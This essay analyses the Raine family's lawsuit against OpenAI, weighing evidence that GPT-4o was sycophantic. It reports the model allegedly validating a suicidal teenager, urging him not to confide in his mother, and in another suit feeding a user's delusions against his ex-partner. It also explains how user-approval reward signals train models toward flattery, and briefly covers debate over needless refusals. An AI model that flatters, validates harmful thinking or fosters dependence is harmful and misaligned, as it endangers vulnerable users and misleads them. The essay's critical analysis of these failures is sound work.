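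In an ambiguous example from Edelson PC, Adam wrote that life is meaningless, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that this "mindset makes sense in its own dark way". The reply calls the mindset sensible, rather than the pain behind it, though it could be read as sympathy. In another exchange on the same theme, ChatGPT asked what still mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family. ChatGPT's question was a better reply, and it is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' description of GPT-4o as "always affirming".

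The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about an update it released in late April 2025 and soon withdrew. Adam had already died, so the admission is weak evidence about the version he used.

There is better evidence that the habit was widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user and not just a claim. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be flattered by a reply that disagrees. With a hopeless user, agreement can instead confirm his low opinion of himself. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the preprint, the average endorsement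 rate for statements about potentially harmful acts, including self-harm, was 47%.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. After eight rounds, those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends, than those who used a version that did not flatter them. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again, which is what "dependence" means in the paper's title. This is much weaker than the emotional dependence that the Raines allege, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes disputes. The experiment does show that agreement can both change a person's judgment and make the chatbot more attractive.

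### From group averages to one teenager

Researchers could hardly test the Raines' claim directly, because they would have to expose suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of harming them. Participants in the existing trials also used chatbots far less than Adam allegedly did. Edelson PC says he averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user less than 28, about an eighth of the average claimed for Adam.

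Even a well-run trial with the right people could not show whether a chatbot's warmth caused a particular person's dependence. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. The warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, which implies rates of roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. So most people who developed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have developed it with a cold one too. The averages don't identify the exceptions, and Adam could have been one.

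The other difficulty is establishing whether dependence or distress came first. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study of 3,843 adolescents, surveyed twice, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports OpenAI's argument that Adam's difficulties came first, but it does not rule out harm from GPT-4o, because two surveys could easily miss a rapid decline in a few teenagers.

 

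*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review that discusses a study with the same result, describes the long-term evidence on adolescents as especially limited. Causation could also run both ways. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which lonely people sought out companion chatbots, then grew more distant from the people around them as they kept using the software.

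### What the counts can prove

Edelson PC counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, six times as many. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, and a referral to a suicide hotline also contains the word, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals, and if each used the word two or three times, they would account for perhaps 200 to 300 of ChatGPT's mentions. The rest could be sympathy, factual answers, warnings or encouragement. The total shows that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide, but someone would have to read and classify the mentions to show that it encouraged him.

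The lawyers also say that OpenAI's moderation classifier, a separate program that scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It gave 181 of them, fewer than half, a score above 50%, and 23 a score above 90%. A score of 90% means that the text very probably concerns self-harm, not that the writer has a 90% chance of coming to harm, and an essay on suicide prevention might also score highly.

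Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that rise is more telling than the total. A single flag is ambiguous, but that many from one 16-year-old's account, week after week, should have worried anyone who saw them.

It is less clear whether any person or system received the scores at the time. The lawyers say OpenAI's software produced them in real time, but cite no internal logs. OpenAI lets outside developers use its classifier, so someone could have generated the scores after Adam's death. If OpenAI had the scores at the time, it ignored them; otherwise, it had failed to use its classifier to monitor Adam's conversations.

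The flags are also hard to reconcile with the family's other figures, which imply about 50 chats a day with self-harm language by April. Either the lawyers defined such language much more loosely than the classifier did, or the classifier missed most of it. It seems to have missed something important, because the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, according to Edelson PC.

The rise to nearly four hours a day is good evidence that ChatGPT had become a large part of Adam's life. But either dependence or worsening distress could have driven the increase, as with the growing number of self-harm chats. The dates of the chats could help to distinguish between these explanations. They would support the Raines' account if long sessions and withdrawal from other people came before his mood worsened, and OpenAI's if each increase in use followed a bad turn elsewhere in his life.

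### Why the flags led to no intervention

A classifier's score has no effect unless the company decides what it should trigger. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's software blocked one of Adam's image requests but never stopped a conversation with him, and OpenAI's rules told the model to continue conversations about self-harm. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police, and that parents did not yet have linked accounts through which it could alert them. The lawyers say OpenAI could also have looked for patterns across whole conversations, which they write "would have revealed" the warning signs. This wording suggests that OpenAI had not done so.

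False alarms are a reason for caution. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so wrongly flagging one user in 10,000 each week would affect more than 90,000 people. That is a strong argument against calling the police automatically, but a much weaker one against showing a crisis line or having a person review an account after months of flags.

OpenAI has since added some of the missing links between detecting distress and acting on it. In September 2025, it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently. It introduced parental controls the same month. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can manage how ChatGPT responds and receive a notice if the system detects acute distress. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive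 similar notices.

These alerts depend on a teenager agreeing to link accounts, which Axios thought could be difficult to achieve, and on the software recognizing the crisis. A system that scored Adam's last image at 0% would not have sent an alert based on that image.

The Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In January 2026, OpenAI instead began using account details and behavior to estimate whether a user is under 18, and applying stricter settings to those it takes to be minors. If the lawyers are right that ChatGPT's memory already included Adam's age, OpenAI should not have needed to estimate it.

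## The wider debate on sycophancy and engagement optimization

Matthew Raine presented the family's claims about GPT-4o's design to the US Senate on 16 September 2025, three weeks after he and his wife sued. Two mothers who are suing Character.AI testified with him. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he described ChatGPT as a homework helper that became a confidant, "always available, always validating". His one request was that OpenAI and Altman guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o off the market.

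In his *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) also cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Altman was guessing how many suicidal people use a very popular product, so his figure doesn't show how many die because of it. It does support Raine's point that the company knew such conversations were common.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to two senators in October, Raine also said that ChatGPT should never discuss self-harm with minors, that Altman should testify, and that Congress should require safety testing and punish companies that endanger children. He said ChatGPT was "designed to build emotional dependency", inferring this from Adam's chats, which grew longer as Adam became more vulnerable.

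Two expert witnesses discussed the design of chatbots in general. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said that chatbots agree with users about almost everything, and that teenagers find this hard to resist because puberty makes them unusually sensitive to social feedback before they have developed good self-control. He added that teenagers need small conflicts with real people to learn empathy and compromise, which an agreeable chatbot does not give them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, said that companies program chatbots to keep users engaged rather than to prioritize safety.

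Neither expert offered internal evidence of any company's motives. The tests Torney described in detail were of Meta's chatbot, not ChatGPT. Nobody from the industry answered the experts. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said he had invited company representatives but none had come.

### How training can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a company can end up with a flattering chatbot without anyone asking for one. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, OpenAI's software scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

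The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, a candid reply gets 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the score and approval the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If quality makes up only 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.74 to 0.60. Over many rounds of training, the model learns to write the kind of reply that scores higher.

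User approval is a useful signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate a reply right after reading it, so the rating can't show whether the advice helped them a month later. A teenager who feels hopeless might well approve of a reply that agrees with him.

Researchers knew of this danger long before Adam used ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021. Anthropic, a rival company, built a test for sycophancy the following year. Both facts support the Raines' negligence claim because they suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem and tested for it.

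### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI concluded that these changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

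The new version had done well in an A/B test, which compares users given a new product with other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too quick to validate people and prolong conversations. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, and the company released the version users preferred.

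Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI described more serious effects, saying the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

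### What the dates do to the argument

OpenAI apologized for "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies from a GPT-4o update whose release began 13 days after Adam's death, so the apology can't show how ChatGPT talked to him. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* introduces the relevant passage with the words "in this update", but Edelson PC omits them from its quotation and gives no date. A profile on the firm's own website, Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), gets the order of events right.

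The Raines have other evidence about earlier versions, and some of it is better than the quotation they chose.

The version that OpenAI restored on 28 April had come out in late March, so it was probably running for about the last two weeks of Adam's life. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI kept it anyway for its gains in math, science and coding. Edelson PC date ChatGPT's alleged advice that Adam not confide in his mother to 27 March, and several other replies they quote to April. The March version may have produced these replies, but it can't have produced the ones they quote from December.

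The best evidence for the earlier months concerns training. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Wall Street Journal reporters Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) investigated how OpenAI used feedback. In the text of their report reposted by Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people who worked on GPT-4o say that OpenAI trained it heavily on user preferences even before its launch in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that too much of it could make the model unsafe. If that is right, every version Adam used came from a process that tends to produce sycophancy, though this doesn't establish how sycophantic each version was.

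Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how sycophantic GPT-4o was when Adam used it. *ChatGPT told them they were special* reports that GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of OpenAI's models on a test called Spiral-Bench, but does not say which version was tested. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for launches until after Adam's death, so it may not have scores from that time either. It could still run its current tests on the versions from September 2024 to April 2025, if it has kept them. The Raines' lawyers would do well to ask a court to order this.

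OpenAI also had some warning before Adam Raine died. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. The emails described unusually intense attachment, though they were about the mysteries of the universe rather than suicide.

### Did flattery raise use, and did OpenAI want it to?

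Commentators often merge the claims that GPT-4o was sycophantic, that its sycophancy made people use it more, and that OpenAI made it sycophantic to increase use. The evidence of sycophancy is good for the spring of 2025 and weaker for the previous autumn.

Sycophancy probably also raised use. In addition to the A/B test, a person who worked on the model told the Journal that training on user signals produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. Each update changed many things at once, so part of the rise may have come from better answers. But versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals had shown little improvement on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, while people on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, loved them. This suggests that people liked the model's manner more than its abilities, which is consistent with the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which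 people were keener to return to a flattering chatbot.

OpenAI's motive is much harder to establish, but the company did watch use closely. By April 2025, how often people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, and managers at staff meetings praised GPT-4o's effect on daily user numbers. When the tone team's view of the April update conflicted with the numbers, OpenAI went with the numbers.

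None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI chose flattery to increase use. The company had listed sycophancy as a behavior to avoid, and it withdrew the April update within days even though the A/B test had linked the update to more frequent visits, though public ridicule was also a good reason to withdraw it. Staff could sincerely have taken higher use as proof of a better product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. That makes it less likely that managers knowingly accepted such harm for the sake of growth, but it is hardly a defense to a claim of negligence.

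OpenAI has said that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. This may well be true, but engagement optimization also includes getting people to return more often, and the company has conceded a good deal on that point. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong described its aim as "healthy engagement" and said that it pays attention to whether users come back, because that shows the product is useful. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to "maximize session duration", but the reporting on internal measures is mostly about daily and weekly use. Their case would be stronger if they also alleged that OpenAI designed it to increase return visits.

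Commentators also cite OpenAI's later growth targets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and fell short. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals". By then the company said it had limited the influence of such signals in training.

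Setting a user target is ordinary business and doesn't require flattery. Turley's message is stronger evidence, because it shows that managers saw the safer model as a commercial problem. But he wrote it six months after Adam's death. To get punitive damages, the Raines need to show what OpenAI knew before then, and the staff warnings about user signals could matter most. It isn't clear from the published accounts who gave those warnings, when, or whether they mentioned people in distress.

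### GPT-4o's replacement and retirement

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it called "less effusively agreeable". Many users were angry. One told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off" someone they had come to see as a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, so it was still available when Raine asked for its withdrawal in September.

The protests are good evidence that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, but they can't show that the attachment harmed them or that OpenAI had planned it. Some people wanted the old model for creative work. The episode does show the commercial pressure on OpenAI, because customers complained that a less flattering model was cold and the company restored the old one.

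OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth people had missed. The figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers had access to the restored model (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some devoted users started building their own versions.

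Five months after his testimony, Raine thus got part of what he had asked for, but OpenAI did not give safety as the reason. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also states that outside developers could keep using the model.

### Social media again, or a failure of training?

Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, told the Journal that social media's years of putting engagement first had caused a mental health crisis among young people, and asked whether AI companies would learn from it. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Years earlier, she had tested OpenAI's technology on questions about suicidal thoughts and had sometimes received disturbing and detailed guidance.

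In *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, published by Tech Policy Press, the policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, blames the race for market share. The director served as a technical expert in the Raines' case and so is not a neutral observer. According to the center's *Litigation Case Study*, the group also helped launch the suit and shaped its public message about sycophancy, memory and anthropomorphic design. Some of the agreement between the lawsuit and its supporters therefore comes from the same source.

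The comparison with social media is only partly right. A social media company ranks posts that other people wrote, whereas OpenAI trains the model that writes the replies. That gives OpenAI more control over what a user reads and makes it harder for the company to defend itself under Section 230. Social media companies also earn more from advertising the longer people stay, while a subscriber who talks to ChatGPT all night pays the same fee as one who asks a single question, and costs more to serve. OpenAI's incentive was probably to win and keep users rather than to lengthen each session.

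Other commentators see a mistake in training. The developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation of the April update to a report on a technical outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug" (Willison (2025)). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames lapses in quality control. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, told The Guardian that driving teenagers to suicide was "not a behaviour the creators intended". He said Adam's case shows an early form of a problem that would become catastrophic if such systems grew smarter.

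Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, holds both views. He told Longreads (2025) that to a corporation, someone slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". Training can produce sycophancy by accident, and a company that counts returning users may then be slow to notice a problem. This seems the most plausible explanation of what happened at OpenAI. It would be enough for strict liability but would make punitive damages harder to win.

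### Doubts about liability and caution

Much of the argument against treating a chatbot's words as a defective product has come from defendants, but courts faced the underlying problem before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom guide after two readers who relied on it became seriously ill.

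The Raines can respond that memory settings and unused warning systems are not speech. Sycophancy is harder to separate from content, because a court can only decide whether a reply was sycophantic by judging what it said. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued at the hearing that AI is a product like a toaster or a car, and that a company should be responsible for it as a carmaker is for bad brakes. Senator Dick Durbin proposed to settle the matter by statute with the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI systems.

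A different worry is that lawsuits will make chatbots too cautious. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said it was working to reduce needless refusals and "preachy" replies, on the principle of "treating adults like adults". Its staff had argued over the same principle in 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, became attached to their chatbots. Some employees thought the arrangement was too risky, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted.

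The objection is weaker when the user is 16. Raine's proposed ban on self-harm conversations covers only minors, so it would not restrict adults if OpenAI could reliably tell adults from minors.

### The same theory in later suits

Later plaintiffs have borrowed much of the Raines' argument. In June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated the claim that Altman had personally overruled safety staff and cut months of testing to a week. Repeating the claim about Altman does not strengthen the thin evidence for it. The lawyers also quote the "disingenuous" admission, which would be much stronger evidence in the case of someone who was using ChatGPT in the last week of April 2025.

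Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from the same month, concerns GPT-4o's conversations with Alice Carrier. The Social Media Victims Law Center is also on the case, which adds another link between complaints about chatbots and complaints about social media.

A suit from April 2026 differs more from the Raines' case because the plaintiff is someone a ChatGPT user allegedly harmed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that GPT-4o was sycophantic towards her former boyfriend, encouraging his delusions and helping him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI could hardly blame her for breaking its terms of use, as it blamed Adam, but she has to show that the company is responsible for what another adult chose to do.
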